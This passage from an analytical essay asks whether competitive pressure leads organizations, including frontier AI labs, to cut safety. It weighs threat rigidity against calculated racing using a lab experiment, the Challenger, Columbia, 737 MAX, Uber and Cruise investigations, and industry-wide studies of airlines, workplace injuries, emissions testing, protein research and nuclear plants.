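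Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, and both failed. They expected people's general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, and it didn't. They also expected players to choose Unsafe less often under a maximum risk of 90% than under 60%, but the rate was about 56% in both groups. The 10% group, added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. So players responded to the difference between 10% and 60%, but not between 60% and 90%. That counts somewhat against careful calculation and is close to what March and Shapira reported about managers and probabilities.

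Fernández Domingos and Han's findings about competition come from exploratory analysis they carried out after seeing that their planned tests had failed. They used 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onward. In their fullest regression, a rival's Unsafe move in the previous round multiplied a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607), enough to raise a 50% chance to roughly 65%. This figure applies to players who had just chosen Safe and whose lead was average. In the preregistered type of model, the coefficient was only 0.282 and just missed statistical significance, so it is plausible but not firmly established that players match a rival's recklessness.

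The effect of being ahead is harder to read because it depends on what both players had just chosen. When both had chosen Safe, the coefficient for each extra step of lead was −0.296, so a larger lead went with fewer Unsafe choices. If the player had instead chosen Unsafe while the rival chose Safe, the regression adds an interaction of +0.466, and the sum is positive. It also has interaction terms for the rival's last move, so a lead has four different effects, one for each combination of last moves.

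| Previous round | Effect of one more step of lead | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both players chose Safe | −0.296 | Down about 26% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −0.078 | Down about 8% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +0.170 | Up about 19% |
| Both players chose Unsafe | +0.205 | Up about 23% |

Players who had just taken a risk, then, tended to play Unsafe less often when they were further behind. Such cases were common, since well over half of all choices were Unsafe. A simpler version of the regression, which estimates a single effect of a lead for all players, gives +0.065, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The regression table has no standard errors for the sums above, so both the positive effects and the small negative one may be due to chance.

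The paper's title is therefore too strong. At most, the data suggest that falling behind tempts previously careful players to choose Unsafe, particularly if their rival has been careful too. Even this may not be causal. Unsafe moves create leads, so players who consistently prefer Unsafe will tend to be ahead, which could bias the estimated effect of a lead upward. Fernández Domingos and Han themselves warn against reading the coefficients as causal.

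The experiment is also a weak test of threat rigidity. Each player was a single person, so there was no hierarchy in which a warning could get lost, and after every round each player saw both sides' moves, earnings, risk and progress. Players' first-round choices only weakly predicted their later ones, which is little evidence of habit, but players didn't have much time to form habits.

### Where the accounts differ and where they overlap

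A lab's response to safety information that takes little time to use is the best test of whether the lab is rigid or calculating. Suppose an external evaluator has already written a report on a lab's new model, and reading it would take an afternoon and delay nothing. A rigid lab would leave the report unread, but a calculating lab would read it, because it could ignore a useless report and may find a flaw that it can fix without losing time. Skipping a six-week test would be much weaker evidence of rigidity, since a calculating lab might skip it too.

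However, the information has to carry little risk for the lab as well as being inexpensive. A lab might calculate that it is better off not knowing and decline even a free test, because a bad result could reach a court, a regulator or the press. Collecting a warning is also different from publishing it, since the advanced labs in Ding's model know about findings that they withhold from others.

A lab that is gambling to catch up is harder to distinguish from a rigid one here. Its managers may read the report but give its probabilities little weight, which looks much like the restriction of information. But March and Shapira say managers usually treat probabilities this way. Threat rigidity predicts a change, so the lab's response has to be compared with how it treated similar reports before the pressure rose.

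All three accounts can explain a shorter testing window. Caution near the point of failure is also ambiguous, because George and colleagues note that prospect theory's predictions come to resemble those of threat rigidity when losses and uncertainty are extreme. Copying a rival could be calculated, since matching a competitor's speed protects a lab's chance of winning. It could also be rigid, since George and colleagues expect organizations that fear losing control to conform to established peers. A lab may also keep a familiar routine simply because it is the easiest option that works.

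A lab can fit more than one account. The newspapers Gilbert studied spent boldly on digital ventures but ran them using habits from print. George and colleagues predict that managers who can't tell what kind of threat they face will combine substantive and symbolic actions that go in different directions. For example, a lab could speed up its releases and announce a stricter safety framework in the same month.

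The predictions below apply the three accounts to a frontier lab. They extrapolate from research on other organizations and from models. The cases in which a lab holds a narrow lead or can no longer catch up distinguish gambling from calculation better than the case of the unread report does.

| Situation | Rigid lab | Lab gambling to catch up | Calculating racer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety report arrives that costs nothing to read or act on | Leaders ignore it or never receive it | Leaders read it but give its probabilities little weight | Leaders read it and fix what they can without delay |
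| The usual tests no longer fit the new model | Runs the usual tests | Tries unfamiliar shortcuts | Changes the tests if the expected benefit exceeds the cost |
| The lab leads, but a rival is close | Narrows its attention if leaders feel threatened | Takes less risk, because it is meeting its target | Cuts safety to protect the lead |
| A rival moves too far ahead to catch | Loosens control if staff no longer expect to win | Takes more risk until the lab's survival is in doubt | Stops cutting safety, because it can no longer win |
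| An enforceable rule slows every lab equally | Keeps its habits while it still feels threatened | Keeps gambling while it is below its target | Restores testing promptly |
| Leaders decide who approves a release | Fewer and more senior people | No clear prediction | Fewer people only if this saves useful time |

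## What did accident investigations find about safety decisions under competitive pressure?

Experiments and models leave out most of the context of a real safety decision, such as contracts, reporting lines and a launch date that everyone knows. Accident investigators can reconstruct much of this by questioning the people involved and reading their messages. Five cases are useful here: the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018, and a crash in October 2023 that the robotaxi company Cruise handled badly.

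The investigators recorded who knew what and who made the decisions, but none of them set out to test threat rigidity, so matching their findings to the hypothesis requires interpretation.

### The night before Challenger's launch

NASA had promoted the shuttle as a routine and economical way into space, which meant flying it often. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, found that NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, although nine flights in 1985 had already strained its staff and equipment. Budget cuts had left it short of spare parts, so workers took parts from one shuttle for use in another, including 45 for Challenger before its last flight. The pressure came from the schedule and from commitments to customers. The commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA pressed for a launch on the day of the accident.

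Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets to keep hot gas from escaping. Cold makes rubber stiff, and on 27 January 1986 forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time the next morning. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, feared that the rings would seal too slowly. That evening, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a conference call about this concern.

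Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. This was the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight, and soot had blown past the main seal on that flight. The evidence was far from conclusive. Gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and the engineer Roger Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concern when asked. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and said the rule might force NASA to wait until April.

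Thiokol's staff then asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, said they needed to make a management decision. Boisjoly, with photographs of the soot, and his colleague Arnold Thompson, with a sketch of the joint, kept arguing until they saw that they were getting nowhere. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching.

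The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to "accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that NASA's remarks had influenced him much.

The dispute never reached the officials in charge of the launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager at Marshall, testified that he had decided not to report it to them. Around midnight he and Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, to warn him that NASA could lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered that issue a matter for his own level and believed Thiokol and Marshall had resolved it. The next morning a booster joint failed, and all seven astronauts died.

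The Challenger launch decision is the clearest example of constriction of control in the five cases, at least inside Thiokol, where four managers made a decision that had belonged partly to engineers. At NASA the decision also stayed with a few people, but they were middle managers who kept it from their superiors. The 1981 threat-rigidity hypothesis predicts that control will move up the hierarchy, so it fits Thiokol better than NASA.

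The evidence on familiar routines is also mixed. NASA had no procedure for an objection on the eve of a launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which compares the two shuttle accidents, says the participants reverted to the hierarchical format of their usual flight reviews. Mulloy also defended a safety rationale from 1982. But Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, and that on this night it was trying to prove they weren't. Under pressure, the participants kept the review format but dropped the rule that made it protective, which was that safety had to be proved. Threat rigidity doesn't predict this, because demanding that proof was their most practised habit.

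### Three requests for pictures of Columbia

By 2002 NASA was in political trouble because the International Space Station was late and over budget. To regain the confidence of the White House and Congress, it had committed to launching a section of the station called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that meeting this date had come to require ten flights in less than 16 months. NASA headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Senior managers told the board that there was no undue pressure, but the board believed the workforce, who said there was.

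About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA's photo analysts saw the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. Military telescopes or satellites might have gotten a clear view while the shuttle was in orbit.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* lists three requests for images of the shuttle in orbit and at least eight other missed chances to discover the damage. The head of the photo group made the first request. Engineers at a contractor passed the second through their manager. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, sent the third by email, asking whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

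On 21 January a NASA manager asked the Defense Department what it would take to get images. The next morning another manager asked the department to start planning for them, and it began. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for the images. They knew of none, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked the team analysing the strike. Its engineers then heard that they would have to show a "mandatory need", which meant establishing that the damage was bad before they could get the images they wanted for assessing it.

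Meanwhile, the engineers had to rely on a computer model called Crater, which Boeing had calibrated on debris of about three cubic inches. They believed the foam was 640 times larger. The analyst who ran the model had used it only twice before. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the model normally overestimated damage. When another manager summarized their work for Ham's team on 24 January, he left out their charts, and nobody asked a technical question. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

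Of these cases, Columbia provides the best evidence for restriction of information. The military was already preparing to take the images, so they resemble the unread safety report that can distinguish a rigid organization from a calculating one. Ham did have reasons, since she worried that turning the shuttle would interrupt its experiments and thought that nothing could be done about any damage. But the board found no evidence that anyone at NASA or its contractors had checked how good the images would be or how hard they would be to get, and a careful calculation would have started with those questions. Rocha's email also recalled that NASA had obtained such help in the early 1980s, when it was worried about missing tiles, so its managers had once been more willing to look. But much besides the pressure had changed in the twenty years since.

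Ham was quite interested in foam, but mainly in what it meant for the next launch. After an earlier strike, managers had approved further flights on the argument that foam had never endangered a shuttle. In an email during Columbia's mission, Ham called this rationale "lousy". If the rationale didn't hold up, NASA would have to delay the next flight and perhaps Node 2. Her attention had narrowed to the threat to the schedule, roughly as the threat rigidity hypothesis predicts, although the threat to the crew was much more serious.

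Control did not obviously tighten. Ham already had authority over the mission, and the board described decision-making after the launch as decentralized and loosely organized. Her team met only five times during the 16-day flight, although the rules required daily meetings.

### Boeing extends the 737

The pressure on Boeing came from Airbus, which in December 2010 launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft to replace the 737, which first flew in 1967. In July 2011 American Airlines, a long-standing Boeing customer, agreed to buy 260 Airbus jets. The next month Boeing's board approved a 737 with new engines instead of a new aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) describes the resulting plane as the twelfth derivative of the 737. The Federal Aviation Administration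 (FAA) approved it in March 2017 by amending an existing certificate.

The 737 MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. A false reading from a single sensor could trigger it repeatedly. Boeing also wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost airlines money and taken pilots off their rosters. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training.

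This gave Boeing a strong reason to play down MCAS. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. According to notes from a 2013 meeting at Boeing, describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more demands for certification and training. Boeing later got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

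Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that the five main factors House investigators identified included production pressures, faulty design assumptions and a culture of concealment. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" in its announcement of the final report, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

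Updating an aircraft for the twelfth time looks like reliance on a familiar routine. But an update was also quicker and cheaper than a new design and spared airlines the retraining, so a company weighing its commercial interests could have made the same choice without any rigidity.

The threat-rigidity hypothesis uses "restriction of information" to mean that decision-makers take in less, so concealment doesn't count as restriction either. Boeing had the test pilot's result and the notes on certification, and kept regulators and pilots from understanding what they meant. That is closer to the labs in Ding's model, which know about a danger and choose not to publicize it. Senior executives may well have known less than the engineers did, but how far the information spread inside Boeing is a separate question.

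### A test car and a robotaxi

Uber was competing with Waymo, a sister company of Google, to launch driverless taxis. On 18 March 2018, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian because Uber's developers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was watching a video on her phone.

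Managers of Uber's self-driving unit made the important decision months before the crash, when they cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber could check recordings to see whether its drivers were paying attention but rarely did. Five days before the crash, manager Robbie Miller also emailed executives to warn that the cars were routinely having accidents. So Uber neglected information it already had. But the board blamed the driver's inattention and a weak safety culture, not the race with Waymo, and removing the second person was a departure from routine, whereas threat rigidity predicts that people fall back on routine. The case shows poor safety management at a company with rivals, but it is limited evidence that competition was the cause.

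Cruise's main failure was in how it told regulators about a crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. By the time Cruise's staff met regulators the next day, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Staff planned to rely on the full video to show it, but a poor internet connection interfered with some showings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

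Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. It did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators. Cruise's leaders had fixated on correcting news reports that their car had caused the first collision. This fits one part of the 1981 argument well, that a group becomes more united when it blames a threat on an outside cause. A human driver had in fact started the accident, which probably made it easier to overlook what the robotaxi did next. The threat was to Cruise's reputation and permits, and only indirectly to its position against Waymo.

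| Case | Main pressure | Restriction of information | Constriction of control | Familiar routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Schedule, budget and customers | Launch officials never heard of the engineers' objection | Four managers took over Thiokol's decision | The usual review format and a 1982 rationale, but with the burden of proof reversed |
| Columbia | Schedule, budget and politics | NASA cancelled the request for images | | An old rationale about foam and a model for small debris |
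| Boeing 737 MAX | Commercial rivalry | | | A twelfth version of the 737 |
| Uber | | Managers rarely reviewed recordings of drivers | | |
| Cruise | Reputation and permits | Leaders concentrated on the first collision | | |

An entry in the table means only that the behaviour occurred. The behaviour is threat rigidity only if it was a response to the threat, and for most entries the investigators had no earlier period to compare it with.

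### Rivals, deadlines and budgets

Only Boeing was clearly responding to a competitor, and its case has fewer signs of rigidity than any other except Uber's. The two shuttle accidents have the most, and NASA was a government agency that most feared losing political support.

NASA faced some commercial pressure before the Challenger accident. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) concluded that the agency had tried to turn itself into a "quasicompetitive business operation", putting productivity ahead of safety, and that Congress and the White House had encouraged this by asking for internationally competitive prices. But the Presidential Commission thought part of the problem was too little competition. In its recommendation on flight rates, reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, it said that the country's reliance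 on the shuttle as its main launcher had created "relentless pressure" to fly more often.

The kinds of pressure also differ in who can relieve them. NASA's leaders could have moved the Node 2 date, though with some political damage, and the managers who set it had originally assumed they could do so if necessary. Boeing had no such control over competition from Airbus. A company in its position can slow down only if it accepts losing some sales or if something slows its rival too. Lessons from the shuttle about unrealistic deadlines may therefore be more useful to a frontier lab that set its own launch date than to one that is losing customers to a better model.

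### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes the shuttle accidents to the normalization of deviance, a process that requires no sudden threat. People gradually come to accept events that their own rules prohibit. For example, a part comes back with unexpected damage, engineers study it and judge the risk acceptable, and the next flight returns safely. The engineers then treat that flight as evidence that the damage is tolerable, so accepting slightly worse damage looks like a small step.

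The O-rings followed this pattern closely. NASA's design did not allow for any erosion, but the rings eroded on flight after flight. In July 1985, after a seal failed, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last one, and the Presidential Commission found that the most senior launch officials knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. NASA treated foam similarly. NASA's rules did not allow the fuel tank to shed debris, but over 113 missions staff came to see foam strikes mainly as a maintenance problem.

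Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Presidential Commission that investigated the Challenger accident, compared flying the shuttle with known faults to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this comparison was possible only in hindsight. Someone playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may be fatal, but NASA's managers assessed one launch at a time, and each decision seemed correct to them.

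The House Committee on Science and Technology reached a compatible conclusion in 1986. It agreed that Marshall's managers should have reported the engineers' objection, but rejected the idea that poor communication was the underlying problem. Information about the faulty joints had reached every level of shuttle management. Senior people at NASA and Thiokol had made poor technical decisions about the joints for years, and had kept the shuttle flying during a 27-month repair programme. The committee also worried that NASA's internal communications carried too much information for people to pick out what mattered.

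Events in the summer of 2002 offer a rough test between the two explanations. The Node 2 deadline was already in force and Columbia was four weeks from its planned launch when technicians found problems during maintenance of another shuttle. NASA grounded the entire fleet until it had fixed them, which seriously delayed the schedule. If the deadline had simply made managers ignore bad news, we would expect them to have resisted this too. They stopped for a fault they regarded as serious, but a few months later they kept flying with one they had come to accept. Vaughan's account explains this difference much better than threat rigidity does.

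Pressure may still have sped up the drift. Until October 2002, NASA had formally recorded as an anomaly every foam loss it detected from the part of the tank whose foam later damaged Columbia. That October, it declined to do so for the first time, as the last slack in the schedule was disappearing. The board thought the deadline may have influenced this decision. Plausibly, normalization explains why NASA was flying with the faults at all, while acute pressure helps explain why managers resisted the engineers in the last hours before Challenger's launch and during Columbia's flight.

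The board's support for Vaughan is not independent confirmation, because she largely wrote the chapter of its report that compares the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. She doesn't dismiss pressure, and warned afterwards that economic strain and schedule pressure persisted at NASA.

Normalization may also fit Uber, if its managers had grown used to minor collisions. It fits Boeing less well, because some employees seem to have understood what they were playing down and why. It hardly fits Cruise, because the company made its crucial choices in about a day, too little time for standards to slip gradually.

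### Choosing cases by how they ended

The Challenger investigation illustrates the problem with learning from accidents alone. On the call before the launch, people compared only the flights that had O-ring damage, which had occurred in both cold and warm weather. The Presidential Commission plotted those flights by temperature, but the link with cold became visible only in a second plot that included the undamaged flights. In that plot, all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

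These five cases have the same defect as the first plot. People investigated them because they ended badly. Managers elsewhere must often have overruled worried engineers without causing an accident, so no inquiry recorded it. Engineers must also have raised many alarms that turned out to be wrong. Without knowing how often either happens, nobody can work out from accidents how much pressure raises the risk, or whether restricted information is more common before a disaster than on an ordinary day.

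Knowing the outcome also affects what investigators look for and what witnesses say. William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that he would have objected to the launch had he known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it. But at about five on the morning of the launch, he had learned that some Thiokol staff had initially advised against launching below 53°F, and he told no one above him. He may have been sincere, but the warning seemed more important at the hearing than it had before the launch. The board's list of eight missed opportunities for Columbia has a similar weakness. Some of them, such as failing to ask an astronaut for more film, look important only to someone who knows about the hole in the wing.

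Some investigators also had interests of their own. The majority party's staff wrote the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), and Cruise paid for the inquiry into the company.

Accident reports show that capable engineers can have a relevant warning the night before a disaster and fail to get it to the people in charge. No laboratory study of students could demonstrate this. To learn how often competition leads to such failures, researchers have to compare many firms, including those that came under pressure and had no accident.

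## What do comparisons across many firms show about competition and safety?

Several researchers have compared safety records across whole industries. Most measured financial pressure, such as thin profits or heavy debt. Only a few measured rivalry itself, and a firm can be short of money without having a strong competitor.

### Airlines and their profits

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) followed 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She tested whether an airline's operating margin, roughly its profit before interest and tax as a share of sales, predicted its accidents in the following year. An increase of 7.6 percentage points in the margin (one standard deviation) went with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with a typical 1980s record, that would mean about 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

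Bad managers might both lose money and neglect safety, which would produce the same pattern. Rose also compared each airline with its own long-run average. The estimated effect was larger and more precise, so differences in competence between airlines probably don't explain it.

The effect on accidents seemed strongest among small airlines, and Rose found no clear effect among large ones. Small Japanese shipbuilders also became careful with money when their returns fell, but a small airline that saves by postponing maintenance puts its passengers at greater risk.

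Rose's data also cover the period after 1978, when the US government stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes, which greatly changed competition. She found no increase in accident risk afterwards. *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (Raghavan and Rhoades, 2005) used more years of data and found that accidents per departure had been rising since 1978. Raghavan and Rhoades worried that the industry was growing faster than its safety was improving, so growth, as well as competition, may have affected safety.

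Peter Madsen reached a different conclusion about profits in a 2013 study of 133 US airlines, which had 915 accidents between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its financial target. An accident was 7% less likely for each 10% deviation from the target, in either direction. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents.

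Madsen's result doesn't fit prospect theory well, since an airline far below its target should be most tempted to gamble. It is also hard to reconcile with Rose's finding that less profitable airlines have more accidents, although she measured profit itself and Madsen measured distance from a target. A plausible explanation for Madsen's result is that skimping on maintenance can save enough money to help an airline that would fall just short of its target, but not one that would miss it by a lot.

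### Earnings forecasts and injuries

Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found something similar outside aviation. Analysts forecast the profits of public companies, and investors can punish a company severely for missing the forecast by a cent a share. Caskey and Ozel compared injury records from 2002 to 2011 at the workplaces of 868 firms. They checked whether injuries were more common at firms that had met the forecast exactly or beaten it by no more than two cents, since managers at these firms had probably worked hardest to reach it.

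*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Caskey and Ozel's summary of their own research, puts the injury rate at firms that just met earnings forecasts about 12% higher than at others. *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* (UCLA Anderson Review) gives a range of 5% to 15%, and reports raw rates of one injured employee in 24 at these firms and one in 27 elsewhere. Among firms that just met forecasts, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending or where each worker produced more. Caskey and Ozel take this as a sign that these firms trained and supervised people less and made them work faster or longer.

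The comparison group includes firms that missed the forecast by a cent, whose managers must have felt much the same pressure. The result is therefore more about what firms do to reach a target than about how the pressure feels.

The link was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries raise a firm's insurance costs more, and among firms that depend on government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. In each setting, injuries are more expensive or more visible to the people trying to meet the target. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at firms that more analysts follow, especially where unions or internal oversight are weak. Analysts may therefore increase the pressure on a firm while also making its safety lapses harder to hide.

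### Debt, cash and booms

Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) studied whether firms cut it when money is tight. They matched US injury records to the accounts of 2,251 firms from 2002 to 2009, giving 43,721 yearly observations of individual workplaces. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year. They note that this effect is larger than earlier estimates of the effect of a safety inspection that ends in a penalty.

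Past debt predicted injuries but future debt did not, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt. Even so, Cohn and Wardlaw warn against treating this result as strong evidence of cause. They looked for better evidence in three events that changed some firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 a temporary tax cut let US firms bring home foreign profits cheaply.
- In 2007 and 2008 the financial crisis hurt firms whose debts happened to fall due at the time.
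- Swings in the oil price changed how much money oil companies had for their other businesses.

In each case they compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. Injuries generally fell when firms gained cash and rose when they lost it. By their estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce a firm's injury rate by about 8% to 12%. The oil test includes only 19 affected firms, but an unrelated cause could account for the findings only if it produced consistent results in all three events. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety also gets worse after a firm breaks the terms of a loan and its creditors press it to cut costs.

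A firm with plenty of money can become more dangerous too. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that injuries and safety violations rose substantially at US metal mines when world metal prices went up. Higher prices gave the mines more cash, which by itself reduced injuries, but they also made time spent on safety cost more in lost sales, and this second effect was larger. Cohn and Wardlaw found the opposite, probably because they looked at oil companies' other businesses, where a higher oil price brings in cash without making lost production time more costly.

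This is hard to explain by threat, because the mines were doing well and their managers had an opportunity. A frontier lab with record sales and more customers than its computers can serve may be in the same position, with money for safety work but a strong reason not to wait for it.

### Garages competing for customers

The best statistical evidence on rivalry comes from car emissions tests. New York State licenses private garages to perform the tests and sets the price, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can compete by passing cars that should fail. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to that garage the next year, and the garage loses the repair work too.

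In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after they adjusted for neighbourhood and the car's model, age and mileage. Only 7% of cars failed, so with each additional rival, about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead.

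Bennett and his co-authors checked whether something other than competition could explain the leniency. Facilities that test only their owner's vehicles, such as police cars, have no customers to lose, and nearby rivals did not make them more lenient. Rivals also made little difference to results for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages. The effect of competition was larger for older cars, where the rules made it easier for a mechanic to cheat by erasing stored fault codes just before the test. Competition also increased leniency more at new garages than at established ones.

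Competition had this effect even though the state was enforcing its rules. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

Carmakers may respond in the same way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes models that combine real-world emissions with measures of competition, and reports that fiercer competition goes with more cheating.

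Both cases depend on customers who benefit from the misconduct, or at least don't suffer from it. A driver wants the car to pass and bears only a small share of the harm from its pollution, whereas an airline passenger has good reason to want careful maintenance. Because the garages are also the inspectors, the study may be more relevant to external evaluators than to AI labs. If labs can choose their evaluators, they may replace one that delivers unwelcome findings with a less demanding competitor.

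### Racing to solve a protein

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the team that publishes a structure first gets most of the credit. Working longer improves the structure but increases the risk that another team will publish first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured the consequences using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these structures. The archive includes a score for how well each structure fits the experimental data, so the measure of quality doesn't depend on how famous the protein is.

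Hill and Stein predicted each protein structure's potential, meaning how many citations it would attract, from facts that scientists knew before they started. Compared with structures near the bottom of the range (the 10th percentile), those near the top (the 90th) were 60% more likely to be in a race. Teams completed them more than two months sooner, and the finished structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

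Hill and Stein tested whether work on promising proteins was worse because those proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for complexity barely changed the results. A better test compared other scientists with government-funded "structural genomics" groups, which solve proteins to fill gaps in the archive and publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with over 80% for other scientists. If difficulty were the explanation, quality should drop just as much on promising proteins for the structural genomics groups as for other scientists, but it dropped less.

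They also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project appeared. Researchers who thought a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. This is about as close as the statistical literature gets to a lab's decision to shorten testing after a rival's release.

Winning a scientific race brings a smaller reward than scientists' rushing suggests. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams who lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. iSchools, a group of university information schools, reports that they were nearly 20% less likely to publish in a top journal, and that the 877 structural biologists surveyed for the study greatly overestimated both the chance and the cost of losing. These scientists were therefore rushing partly because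 they misjudged the race. This fits threat rigidity, which depends on perceived danger, but it also fits a calculation based on a wrong estimate.

Other teams later recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on these wasteful repairs since 1971, at roughly $120,000 per structure.

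### When nuclear plants entered the market

Nuclear power is the strongest counterexample. Starting in the late 1990s, many US states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Critics expected the new owners to economize on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that stayed under price regulation, which removes any trend that affected both groups.

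If anything, safety improved at the sold plants. Hausman found fewer unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and lower radiation exposure among workers. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare. The plants also produced more electricity over the same period, so they did not become safer by running less.

Her explanation is that a reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever it stops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day and earns $20 on each. A day offline then costs $480,000. If a $1 million repair removes a 10% chance of a 30-day shutdown, it saves $1.44 million on average, and an owner who cares only about profit will pay for it. Under the old system, regulators set prices to cover a utility's costs, so the utility had less to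 lose from an outage.

The argument depends heavily on the regulator. If a lax regulator cut the chance of a shutdown to 5%, the same repair would save only $720,000 and the owner would skip it. Hausman says her result might not hold under weaker safety rules, or at a plant near closure, whose owner has few future profits to protect. Owners also have limited liability for a catastrophe, so profit alone gives them too little reason to prevent one. The quality of inspection matters too. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (*Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, 2025) found slightly better emergency-training scores at US plants with more experienced inspectors.

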